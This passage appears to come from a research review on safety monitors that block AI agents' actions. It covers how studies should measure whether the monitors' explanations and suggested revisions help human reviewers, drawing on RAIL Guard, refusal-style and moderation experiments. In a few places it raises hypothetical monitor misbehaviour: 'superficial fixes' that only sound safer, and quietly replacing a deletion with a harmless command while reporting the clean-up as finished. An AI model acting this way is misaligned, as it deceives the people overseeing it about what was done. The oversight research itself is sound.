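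The effect on finished tasks was less clear. Overall success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Four of the models did better with feedback, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The feedback probably didn't cause this drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only without feedback, the run with feedback never received a denial. Since the customers were simulated too, the experiment gives no evidence on whether a person would find the same hints useful.

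### Rewriting until the score passes

LEANGUARD can prove that a revision passes its policy because the policy consists of exact rules. Qualities like fairness or helpfulness don't have such rules, so a monitor that tries to improve them needs another way to tell whether a revision worked. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) uses a model to score a text from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency, and sends the text back for revision if its overall score is below 7. Verma, Prasun and Kumar work at Responsible AI Labs, which makes the system.

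Of 4,276 answers from four chatbots, 426 scored below 7, and the researchers tried to improve these in three ways. When the original model simply tried again without feedback, 49.1% of the answers eventually passed. When it received RAIL Guard's criticisms, 60.3% passed. The pass rate with criticisms rises to 86.6% without transparency, accountability and inclusivity, three qualities on which most answers from every model failed. When a separate model rewrote the answers with instructions to satisfy all eight qualities, 96.9% passed.

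The most successful method also made the answers less useful. GPT-5.2 rated them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and the average fell 22.3%, from 4.70 to 3.65. Answers that the original model revised with feedback averaged 4.78. So the rewriting model seems to have removed much of what the user wanted along with the problem.

When the original model revised its own answers with feedback, 169 of the 426 revised answers still failed, and 21 of those were worse than the originals. Verma and colleagues report this as 12.4%, which is the share of failed revisions. The share of all 426 is about 5%, which is still often enough that a monitor should compare a revision with the original before recommending the revision.

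The agent tests covered 400 scenarios with each of the four models. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out an unsafe tool call in 10.6% of runs. The rate was 7.7% when RAIL Guard checked each call beforehand, and 7.1% when agents could also revise their plans after a block. The difference between the last two rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614), so most of the benefit may have come from the blocks alone. None of the 31 attempts to revise a plan led to a different unsafe call, which is encouraging, but with so few attempts the true rate could still be close to 10%.

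A more basic problem with the scores on the chatbot answers is that RAIL Guard both criticized the answers and decided whether the revisions were good enough. A rewriting model that had only learned to meet RAIL Guard's criteria would get the same 96.9%. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based scores may be systematically biased and call for a human study to check whether experts agree with the scores.

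### Accept, edit or reject

A company that uses a monitor could easily count how often reviewers accept, edit or reject its revisions, but a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the revisions are good. Suppose that 70 of 100 revisions are good and 30 are bad, and a reviewer accepts 65 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones. The acceptance rate is 85%, even though the reviewer accepted two thirds of the bad revisions. Researchers therefore need some cases where they know the right answer, and they should report separate acceptance rates for good and bad revisions.

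Edits are more informative, since they show that the reviewer found the suggestion worth keeping but not quite right. Counting the words or characters the reviewer changed works reasonably well for text but can be badly misleading for commands. One misplaced space can make a delete command act on two directories instead of one, while a reviewer can rewrite a long comment without changing what the command does. Comparing the effects of the suggested and edited commands would be better, for example with the list of changed files that the monitor Caper compiles in its trial runs.

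The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as the same revision. Papotti and colleagues report that 42% of developers at Facebook accepted an automatic repair tool's fixes unchanged. The figure rises to 61% when the count includes fixes that do the same thing in a different style and fixes that the tool had ranked lower. For a monitor, the rate of exact acceptance better measures how much work a suggestion saved, while the broader rate better measures whether it pointed the reviewer in the right direction.

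Reviewers who reject a revision should also say why, because a developer would respond differently to "I would rather ask the user" than to "this doesn't free enough space." A short form could list the six tests as possible reasons.

These counts don't show whether a better revision was possible. To find out, researchers could ask an experienced engineer to write an alternative for each blocked action. Reviewers would then see the engineer's and the monitor's versions, unlabeled and in random order, and choose which to run. They should also be able to choose neither, because in some cases it is best to ask the user.

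It matters that reviewers don't know who wrote which version. In an experiment with 51 programmers that Papotti and colleagues cite, participants trusted code repairs more when the repairs supposedly came from a person. In their own study, Papotti and colleagues asked 72 master's students in computer science to review security patches from automatic tools and decide which to adopt. They then told the students which tool specialised in security, but gave one group false information. A false label can't improve a patch, so if students switch to that tool's patches, the label must be the reason. A monitor's suggestions always carry a similar label, because the reader knows they come from a safety system. Researchers could use the same design to measure how much that label affects which suggestions people adopt.

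### Repairs that only look right

Incorrect repairs can mislead developers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, ran a controlled experiment with 20 participants and 160 repair tasks, using reports from automatic repair tools. The reports helped participants fix more bugs correctly, but also reduced the correctness of the patches. Participants spent more time on incorrect patches but were still easily misled by them. So a reviewer who spends a long time on a suggestion may still miss what is wrong with it.

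Bad repairs can be common. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 17 professional developers tried an AI tool that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. Only 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems, and many were placeholder code. These developers had the source code and knew how to read it. A reviewer with one minute and a blocked command might be worse at judging fixes, or better if the command is short. How often reviewers would accept a monitor's bad revisions is unknown.

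To measure that rate, researchers need a label for revisions that only look like improvements. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) includes one in its instructions to human annotators. The annotators read a chatbot's answer, a user's complaint about it and a revised answer, then decided whether the revision had dealt with the complaint. They were to answer no if the revision ignored the complaint, dealt with only part of it, fixed it but broke something else, or was a "superficial fix". For example, the chatbot might say it has made the tone more formal but leave the text unchanged.

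A monitor could do the same with the backups by suggesting "safely archiving outdated files" with a command that still deletes them, or by adding a confirmation prompt that the agent answers itself. Both revisions sound more careful than the original but remove none of the risk. The study's annotators recorded only yes or no, so their data doesn't show how common superficial fixes were. A study of monitors should also record the reason for each answer, since a superficial fix is more likely to fool a reviewer than a revision that ignores the problem.

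The labels were much more reliable when the researchers knew what the error was. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in some answers, such as a missing condition in a command that deletes database records. On these answers, the human labels agreed well with a model judge's, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators also said they couldn't rule out new errors elsewhere in the revised answers. A small trial in which people compared two revised answers directly went badly because the answers were long and covered many subjects. Comparing two short commands should be easier, provided reviewers can also see what each command would do.

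Biolo and colleagues use tests rather than a reader's judgment to decide whether a patch is secure. A patch must pass both the tests that the developer can see and a further set of security tests that the developer never sees. The hidden tests are meant to catch "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave the vulnerability open. Biolo and colleagues plan an experiment with 60 freelance developers, who will repair some programs with an AI assistant and others without one. In a pilot with eight PhD students, there were two fake fixes among 16 repairs without the assistant and none among 16 with it. They expect the opposite result, but the pilot is too small to be strong evidence. The students also said that they knew little about the vulnerabilities and trusted the assistant's output with little checking.

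Hidden tests would suit monitors well. For the backups, the reviewer could see how much disk space a revision frees. After the reviewer accepts it, the researchers could try to restore a file from last month. If the revision had moved the backups without checking the transfer, the restore might fail even though 20 GB had been freed.

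## Studies that ask people to rate explanations and revisions

Asking people is the simplest way to learn whether they find the backup message clear and its suggested revision sensible. Collecting ratings also costs far less than planting blocks in a real deployment. The closest studies concern chatbots that explain an answer or refuse a request, rather than monitors that block an agent. Their designs transfer easily to monitors, but their results may not, because people lose less when a chatbot won't list famous memes than when a block stalls their software release.

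### Scales, pairs and rankings

On a rating scale, people read one message and score it on a named property, for example clarity from 1 to 5. Because people score each message on its own, ratings can reveal that every message in a set is poor. However, one person's 3 may be another person's 4, and scales with different names can end up measuring the same thing. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people to rate a chatbot on 13 items, including how likable, competent, trustworthy and useful it was. The answers rose and fell together so closely that a factor analysis, which looks for the separate traits behind a set of answers, found only one, so the 13 items had mostly measured a single general impression.

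In a pairwise choice, people see two messages about the same block and pick the better one. This suits a developer choosing between two versions of a monitor's prompt, but the winner can still be bad. For example, "Violates policy" would probably beat "Error 403", though neither would help an analyst. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) also object that a win or a loss doesn't show what made one text better.

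In a ranking task, people put three or more messages in order. Ranking yields more comparisons per reading, since ordering four messages settles six pairs, but it doesn't show how far apart the messages are. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts and often disagreed. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) reports their agreement as an alpha score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.32 for overall quality, 0.26 for coverage of the important points and −0.1 for freedom from contradictions. The researchers suspected that raters often differed by only one place and that some tended to declare ties. Surprisingly, the raters disagreed most about the reference explanations, which people had written.

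Rankings can also make a new method look better than it is. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), 12 people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. One came from an ordinary prompt and two from versions of the researchers' method. Participants put one of the researchers' two explanations first for overall quality 67.8% of the time, but random ranking would produce about 67%, because the method had two of the three entries. The figures for helpfulness (73%) and avoiding redundancy (76.2%) were somewhat above chance. The version that did best on an automatic test of faithfulness ranked slightly below the other version for overall quality.

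### A rubric for the backup message

If a study's only question is "How good was the monitor's response?", someone who agrees with the block may give a high score even if the reason for it was false. For the message with the false claim about a live customer database, a single score would mix the good verdict with the bad reason, so the rubric below has a separate question for each.

| Part | Question | Answers | Best rater |
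|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Should the deletion have run as proposed? | Yes, no, can't tell | User |
| Explanation | Is it true that the deletion fell outside the request? | Yes, no, can't tell | User |
| Explanation | Is it true that nobody could have restored the backups? | Yes, no, can't tell | Engineer |
| Explanation | How clear is the reason? | 1 to 5 | Typical readers |
| Explanation | How respectful is the message? | 1 to 5 | Typical readers |
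| Revision | Can the software tools recreate everything in the build cache? | Yes, no, can't tell | Engineer |
| Revision | Would clearing the cache free enough space? | Yes, no, can't tell | Engineer |
| Revision | What would you do next? | Run it, edit it, ask someone, stop | Reviewer |

Raters should answer the verdict question before they see the monitor's message, because a persuasive message could change their answer. The "can't tell" option also matters, because an analyst who has to answer yes or no can only guess when the user may have approved the deletion by phone. Many "can't tell" answers would suggest that the message doesn't point to the evidence people need.

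The same separation works for pairwise choices. Researchers can keep the verdict fixed, show raters two explanations of the same block and ask which gives the better reason. They can ask separately which of two revisions the raters would run.

### Choosing raters and what to show them

Only the user knows whether the old backups were supposed to be deleted and whether a smaller clean-up would be enough. But the user also wanted the task finished, and irritation at the block could lower every score they give. An engineer who runs the servers can check whether the backups could have been restored, but is a poor judge of clarity because an expert can fill in whatever the message leaves out. Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task, are easy to find in large numbers. They can show whether an outsider understands the message and finds it rude, but most can't tell whether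 a command is dangerous.

Researchers sometimes rate the texts themselves. They understand their own rubric well, but their hopes for the results may bias their scores. In the study by Li and colleagues, the three lead authors did all the human scoring, and they acknowledge that a larger and more diverse group would strengthen the conclusions.

Raters who check facts need the whole case, which for the backups means the request, the full conversation, the command, the contents of the directory and any approval given outside the session. Raters who judge clarity should see only what a real reader would see, because a terse message looks clear to someone who already knows what happened. It is therefore safer to use separate groups for the two tasks.

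Raters also shouldn't know which system wrote which text, or whether a person wrote it, because such labels can sway them, as they can sway reviewers of revisions. In pairwise studies, researchers should randomize the order of the two texts, in case raters favor whichever comes first.

The order of a whole series also matters. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed each participant four styles of refusal, each from a different chatbot, in one of four sequences. Every style appeared once in every position, but the sequences all followed the same cycle, started at different points. In three of them, the chatbot that explained its refusal came right after one that didn't, so its refusal may have looked better by contrast. Fully randomizing the order would avoid this.

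### When 84% agreement is close to chance

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 explanations as a pass or a fail. Each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 84. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only about 0.11, because two raters who each passed 90% at random would be expected to agree on 82.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A passes** | 82 | 8 |
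| **Rater A fails** | 8 | 2 |

If the raters had handed out their passes at random, both would have passed an explanation 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would have failed it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would have agreed on 82% by luck. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond luck, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond luck:

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 0.11

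If each rater had passed half of the explanations instead, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

Whether 0.11 is a problem depends on what the ratings are for. A developer can use them to check whether most explanations are acceptable, since both raters put the share at 90%. But the ratings are nearly useless for finding bad explanations to fix, because the raters agreed on only two of the 18 explanations that at least one of them failed.

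A study should therefore publish the whole table along with the percentage and kappa. It can also report agreement on passes and fails separately. In this example, the second rater agreed with 91% of the first rater's passes but only 20% of the fails, and the same was true in reverse. The study should also give a margin of error for kappa, because so few explanations failed. If the raters had agreed on three fails instead of two, with each still failing ten, kappa would have doubled to 0.22. Including more explanations that are likely to be bad also helps, as long as the study reports that it chose them on purpose.

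Low agreement can come from careless rating, but a user and an analyst may also have good reasons to disagree about the same message, and a majority vote would hide this. Raters who agree may still be wrong. For example, two raters who weren't told about the phone call could easily agree that an unwarranted block was warranted.

### Which explanations people prefer

Li and colleagues studied why people prefer one answer to another in pairwise comparisons. They used two public collections, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, in which people had chosen between answers from different language models. They kept 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench, mostly on maths and logic. Three language models scored the answers on 12 attributes, such as correctness, completeness and repetition, and the lead authors scored a random sample. The researchers then trained a program to predict people's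 choices from the scores and measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

This gave eight analyses, one for each combination of a collection and a source of scores. Correctness was among the five most influential attributes in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Faithfulness was in the top five only once. This may be partly a measurement problem, because Li and colleagues define a rationale as faithful if either the model's actual computation or the evidence supports it, and raters can see only the evidence.

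People preferred correct explanations, which is reassuring, but readers can check the steps in maths. They often can't check a monitor's claim that nobody could restore the backups, so plausibility may matter more there. Some of the other results were unstable. Brevity counted in an answer's favor in three of the analyses and against it in two. With the authors' own scores on MT-Bench, consistency with the question counted against an answer, which is hard to explain except as noise.

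The attribute scores also showed differences that overall preferences did not. People generally preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5-turbo, but on MT-Bench the model judges gave GPT-3.5-turbo better scores for arithmetic and for not contradicting itself. Similarly, one monitor could give clearer reasons while another suggested safer revisions, and a single overall preference would not show this difference.

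*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to a safety monitor. A model judge reads a chatbot's reply to a person in a mental-health crisis, scores how safe the reply is and explains the score. The researchers compared explanations from three prompts. One asked for a single overall score, another asked for yes-or-no scores on five criteria, and the researchers' own "expert" prompt added detailed guidance and reasoning from psychologists to those criteria. Each prompt produced one explanation for each of 400 replies, and pairing the three explanations for each reply gave 1,200 pairs. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology and AI alignment each compared all the pairs, and the result for each pair was decided by majority vote.

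Excluding ties, the expert prompt won 65.3% of its comparisons with the overall-score prompt (250 to 133) and 82.3% of those with the five-score prompt (316 to 68). The five-score prompt beat the overall-score prompt 208 to 171.

These three results don't fit on one scale of quality. The expert prompt beat the five-score prompt by more than four to one, and the five-score prompt was slightly better than the overall-score prompt. Under the usual statistical model for pairwise choices, the expert prompt should then beat the overall-score prompt about 85% of the time, but it won only 65%. The annotators probably valued different things in different pairs, perhaps a single connected argument in some and a list of separate reasons in others. Asking each annotator to rank all three explanations at once would have forced a consistent order and might have hidden this.

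Under the guideline, annotators had to judge whether an explanation was reasonable, referred to specific parts of the reply and matched the score, and to ignore whether the score was correct. This is a sensible way to keep agreement with the score from affecting the ratings, but a well-argued defense of a wrong score can then win. The model judge did give wrong scores, mostly by rating replies as safer than the experts did. The 82.3% therefore doesn't show that the winning explanations would help anyone notice when a score was too generous.

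The kappa of 0.697 that Cai and colleagues report comes from 100 replies that people scored for safety, not from the choices between explanations. For those choices, they describe agreement as acceptable but give no figure. The annotators had also already scored replies themselves with a guideline very similar to the expert prompt, so explanations from that prompt may have appealed to them partly because they were familiar.

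### Ratings from people whose requests were refused

Unlike an annotator, a blocked user wanted something and didn't get it. Zheng and colleagues simulated this with 480 people, who rated 3,840 chatbot responses. Participants were given requests to send, each with a harmless or malicious purpose. For example, a question about the benefits of a balanced diet came either from a nutritionist preparing teaching material or from someone writing a misleading advert for a fad diet. For half of the participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests and refused the malicious ones, and for the other half they did the opposite.

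The refusals came in four styles. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection offered help with a related, safer topic. The fourth, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave a deliberately vague answer without disclosing that anything was left out. The table shows how much each style changed the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with a full answer.

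| Style | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Giving a reason and suggesting a different topic each raised satisfaction by about three quarters of a point over a direct refusal. This is modestly encouraging for monitors that offer a reason or an alternative. Redirection is only roughly comparable to a suggested revision, though, because it changes the topic instead of offering another way to reach the same goal. None of the styles combined a reason with an alternative, as the backup message does.

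More worryingly, participants rated the vague answers as slightly more transparent than the refusals that openly stated a reason, even though the vague answers hid the fact that something was being withheld. A monitor could similarly replace the deletion with a harmless command without saying so and report that the clean-up had finished, and users might rate this highly until the server ran out of space.

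The ratings also depended much more on the style of the response than on whether the chatbot had refused the right requests. One question asked how ethically appropriate the response was, given the purpose of the request. Participants whose chatbots refused the harmless requests and answered the malicious ones gave ratings only 0.38 points lower than participants whose chatbots did the opposite. By comparison, a direct refusal scored 2.36 points lower than a full answer.

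These participants were playing a role, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in it. Many of the requests also looked harmless regardless of their purpose, so a refusal could easily have seemed silly. People might be better able to tell warranted blocks from unwarranted ones when their own backups are at risk.

Nahar and colleagues tested how much an explanation helps when refusals become more frequent. Their 599 participants each read 18 factual questions with prepared chatbot responses. Depending on the group, the chatbot refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, and its other answers were a mix of true and false. Some groups saw only the refusal, while others also saw a short reason, either that the chatbot hadn't found enough relevant information or that the information it found was conflicting.

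When the chatbot refused twice, giving reasons raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. All of these scores are low. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognized the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Their overall ratings of the chatbot did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that asks only for an overall rating at the end could miss how much people disliked the individual refusals.

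Nahar and colleagues assigned the reasons in this experiment and warn against treating them as verified reports of a model's internal state. An invented reason still raised satisfaction by more than half a point when refusals were rare, so a higher rating is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Judging by OpenAI's snapshot, a monitor blocks actions far less often than the chatbot in this experiment refused questions, so the result for infrequent refusals is probably more relevant. However, the chatbot refused because it lacked information, which gives users little to dispute. A monitor blocks actions on safety grounds, and a user may know that the stated grounds are wrong, for example that a deletion described as unauthorized was in fact authorized.

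### What a good rating is worth

The best argument for ratings is that some of what they measure matters even when it doesn't change anyone's decision. A message that accuses a user of sabotage when they only wanted to free some disk space is bad even if the user then makes the right choice, and so is one that takes three readings to understand. The best way to learn whether people find a message insulting or confusing is to ask those who read it, and an experiment that records only their decisions could miss both faults.

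Acceptance can also affect whether people keep using a system. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants' willingness to use the chatbot again fell by 2.98 points after a direct refusal, 2.19 after an explained one and 1.21 after a vague answer. These are stated intentions, and a user at work may have no choice of tool. But if people can switch a monitor off and do so because its messages annoy them, it can't protect them, however accurate it is.

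Even clarity ratings can mislead, because people can think they understand a message when they don't. Someone might give the backup message 5 out of 5 and still believe that the monitor flags every deletion. Researchers can easily check for this by asking raters to restate the monitor's reason in their own words.

Relying on ratings is a bigger problem when researchers want to know whether a person would catch a mistaken block. Raters who see only the backup message don't know whether the user approved the deletion, so the average ratings for clarity and respect could be perfect even if reviewers upheld every unwarranted block.

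Researchers can solve part of this problem by giving raters the full case and asking whether the deletion should have run. The answers show whether people can spot the mistake when they have the evidence, the time and a question that tells them to look for one, but a reviewer in the middle of a release may have none of these. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats an explanation's utility as separate from its plausibility. Testing the utility of a monitor's explanations requires an experiment in which people uphold or override blocks, some of them mistaken. If two messages lead to equally good decisions, the developer should pick the one that people rate as clearer and less insulting.

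## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a monitor's explanation or suggested revision helps people decide what to do about a blocked agent action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one of the closest studies, counts the unwanted agent actions that users let through, but it compares ways of setting permissions, not the messages that come with a block. The evidence on explanations comes from related tasks, such as moderating social media posts, checking facts and reviewing an agent's finished work, and how far it applies depends on how closely those studies resemble decisions about blocked actions.

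### Four versions of the same block

The missing experiment would start with pairs of cases, such as the backup case with and without the user's approval in the chat. Each reviewer would judge a mix of warranted and unwarranted blocks but never see both cases in a pair, because comparing them would reveal what to look for.

Researchers then randomly assign each reviewer to one of four groups, which see the verdict alone, the verdict with the explanation, the verdict with the suggested revision, or all three. Every block appears in all four forms, so a difference between the groups can't come from one group having easier cases. All reviewers can open the request, the chat and the directory listing, and the software records what they open. Reviewers with an explanation may open fewer files than those without one, which saves them work when they still decide correctly, but shows that the explanation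 misled them when they miss the approval in the chat.

The explanations for unwarranted blocks should come from a real monitor that made the mistake itself. A reason invented by a researcher may be too easy to see through, whereas a monitor that overlooks an approval will probably write the same fluent explanation it would write if there were no approval.

The main results for each group are the percentage of warranted blocks and the percentage of unwarranted blocks that reviewers upheld. The second measures overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) made a similar distinction. It gave people AI-written plans with and without errors, and counted missed errors separately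 from needless doubts about sound plans.

Researchers should also record how long each decision took and how confident the reviewer was. Confidence matters because a reviewer who upholds a mistaken block but feels unsure may still phone the user afterwards. Some of the suggested revisions should be faulty too. The group that sees both the explanation and the revision is especially interesting, because a good explanation of the danger could make a bad revision more believable.

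A fifth group could see the proposed action with no verdict. Researchers need this group to tell how many mistakes come from the verdict itself. They don't need it to choose between messages, because real reviewers always know that the monitor blocked the action.

A cheaper design compares each person's answers before and after they see an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing an AI system's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy was 33.67% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The explanations seem not to have improved accuracy, although people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, a problem that studies with separate groups avoid.

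### When an explanation only makes people agree

Suppose the experiment gives these invented results for the verdict alone and for the verdict with an explanation.

| | Verdict alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted blocks upheld | 80% | 92% |
| Unwarranted blocks upheld | 40% | 62% |
| Correct decisions if 80% of blocks are warranted | 76% | 81% |
| Correct decisions if 50% of blocks are warranted | 70% | 65% |

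If 80 of 100 blocks are warranted, reviewers who see only the verdict uphold 64 of those and override 12 of the 20 unwarranted ones, so they make 76 correct decisions. With the explanation, they uphold about 74 and override about 8, for a total of about 81 correct decisions. But if only half of the blocks are warranted and reviewers uphold and override at the same rates, the explanation lowers accuracy from 70% to 65%. It improves accuracy only when more than about 65% of blocks are warranted.

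The reviewers didn't get any better at telling the two kinds of block apart. They simply upheld more of both. A measure called d-prime, from the branch of psychology known as signal detection theory, separates these two effects:

d′ = z(share of warranted blocks upheld) − z(share of unwarranted blocks upheld)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 80% of the curve lies below 0.84, so z(80%) is 0.84. With the verdict alone, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. With the explanation, it is 1.41 − 0.31 = 1.10. A reviewer who upheld the same share of both kinds, for example by guessing, would score 0.

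The measure d′ assumes that each case gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that the block is right, and that the reviewer upholds the block if this impression passes some threshold. Warranted blocks give a stronger impression on average than unwarranted ones, and d′ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. In the example, this difference stayed the same and the threshold dropped. The formula also assumes that the impressions from both kinds of block follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. Confidence ratings help check this assumption because they show how the two percentages would change if the reviewer were stricter or more lenient.

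A real experiment produced a result close to the invented one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people followed the advice more when they saw that the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

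Written explanations in the same experiment improved accuracy, but Mishra and colleagues report that the explanations made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct. When advice is right three quarters of the time, following it more often raises accuracy by itself, as in the 80% row of the table. A monitor that reported "two separate checks both flagged this command" could influence reviewers in the same way, even if both checks had missed the same approval. The analogy is weaker for users, because they often know whether they gave that approval, while few of the participants can have known what a particular car was worth.

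Explanations can also make people rely more on AI advice when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI system's predictions more often when they came with explanations, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and accuracy didn't change meaningfully. The effect may also depend on whether the AI advises people to reject something. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on people who screened ideas, narrative explanations made evaluators particularly likely to follow advice to reject an idea, including some ideas that an expert panel would have kept. A monitor's block is also advice to reject something, so narrative explanations may make people more likely to accept unwarranted blocks, though rejecting an idea feels less like a safety decision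 than stopping a deletion does.

Explanations can also make people more likely to override an AI. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* summarises an experiment in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI recommendation if its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. Those overrides were no more accurate. Similarly, a monitor that cites something suspicious, such as the word "backups" in a file path, might lead people to override more of its blocks, whether or not the blocks were warranted. If researchers only counted overrides, such an explanation would appear to reduce overreliance.

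### How many decisions are enough

Suppose that reviewers with only the verdict correctly override 50% of unwarranted blocks, and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 60%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The usual formula gives the number of decisions about unwarranted blocks that each group needs:

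n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula divides by the square of that difference, so detecting an improvement of five points instead of ten takes about four times as many decisions.

The formula treats every decision as independent, as if 384 people had each judged one unwarranted block. Asking each person to judge eight costs less, but some people override blocks readily and others rarely do, so eight answers from one person provide less information than eight answers from different people. If answers within a person correlate at 0.1, each group needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many decisions, or about 653. That requires about 82 people per group, or 328 across all four groups.

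Each person also has to judge warranted blocks. If half of the blocks are warranted, each person judges 16 in total, but if 80% are, each judges 40. An even split makes the study shorter but less realistic, and people who notice that the monitor is wrong half of the time may start to distrust it. Giving each person more blocks reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. A group still needs 60 people if each judges 16 unwarranted blocks, and at least about 39 however many blocks each judges.

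These numbers are for comparing two groups. Testing whether adding a revision changes the effect of an explanation by ten points would take roughly twice as many people in every group. Few studies of explanations come close to this size, so "no significant difference" often means only that the study was too small to detect one.

### Professional moderators

Content moderators, a little like analysts who review blocks, decide whether something that a system or a user has flagged really breaks a rule. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 with no explanation, 800 with a generic explanation and 800 with a structured one. The generic explanation was the text of the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken. The structured explanation highlighted the relevant words and labelled them,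 for instance marking one word as the target of the abuse and the next few as a dehumanizing comparison.

Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds a post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which adds up to about 35 minutes in an eight-hour day. Generic explanations made no measurable difference. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, and another 12% said they ignored them.

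Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Calabrese and colleagues tested this with two sorts of error: posts that broke no rule (10% of the total) and posts that broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation (another 10%). Accuracy did not fall on either. With about 2,000 decisions on harmless posts in each setting, the study had far more chances to detect overreliance than most. Its measure of accuracy was imperfect, though, because it compared the moderators' decisions with labels from crowd workers, who may have been wrong more often than the moderators.

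The gain in speed also varied between people. Nine moderators got significantly faster with structured explanations, thirteen didn't change and three got slower. All three who got slower had started with the structured explanations, when the posts were still unfamiliar. A study of monitors should therefore give reviewers some practice cases before timing them.

Claude Code's rule names are generic explanations of the kind that moderators mostly skipped. The structured alternative would highlight the directory path in the command and label it "outside the request", then highlight the delete command and label it "cannot be undone". This seems worth trying, though probably not for the time saved, since an analyst who sees a dozen blocks a day would save only a second or so on each. The finding on accuracy also applies poorly here, because a moderator can see from the post itself that an explanation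 is wrong, but an analyst can't tell from a deletion command whether the user approved it.

The structured explanations were also better than a model could have produced at the time. The best available model scored only 53 out of 100 at generating them, so the researchers took human annotations from a dataset and edited them further. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but that doesn't show how often a current monitor would label the right part of a command.

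No published study appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment with professional moderators. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a moderation system that combines several models and explains its decisions, starting with a one-line summary and giving details on demand. Its developers checked 120 explanations against the system's log, and all of them matched. This check doesn't show whether the explanations would help moderators decide faster or better. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, still names faster, more accurate and more consistent judgments as the main purpose of such explanations. For professionals, the 2024 experiment supports only the claim that explanations make judgments faster.

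Even the gain in speed may not hold elsewhere. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decisions, participants took 36.0 seconds a case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined textual and visual one. An explanation speeds people up only if it saves them more time than it takes to read. A few highlighted words in a short post easily do that, but a paragraph about the backups would do so only if it saved the reviewer from opening the chat.

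### Checking an agent's finished work

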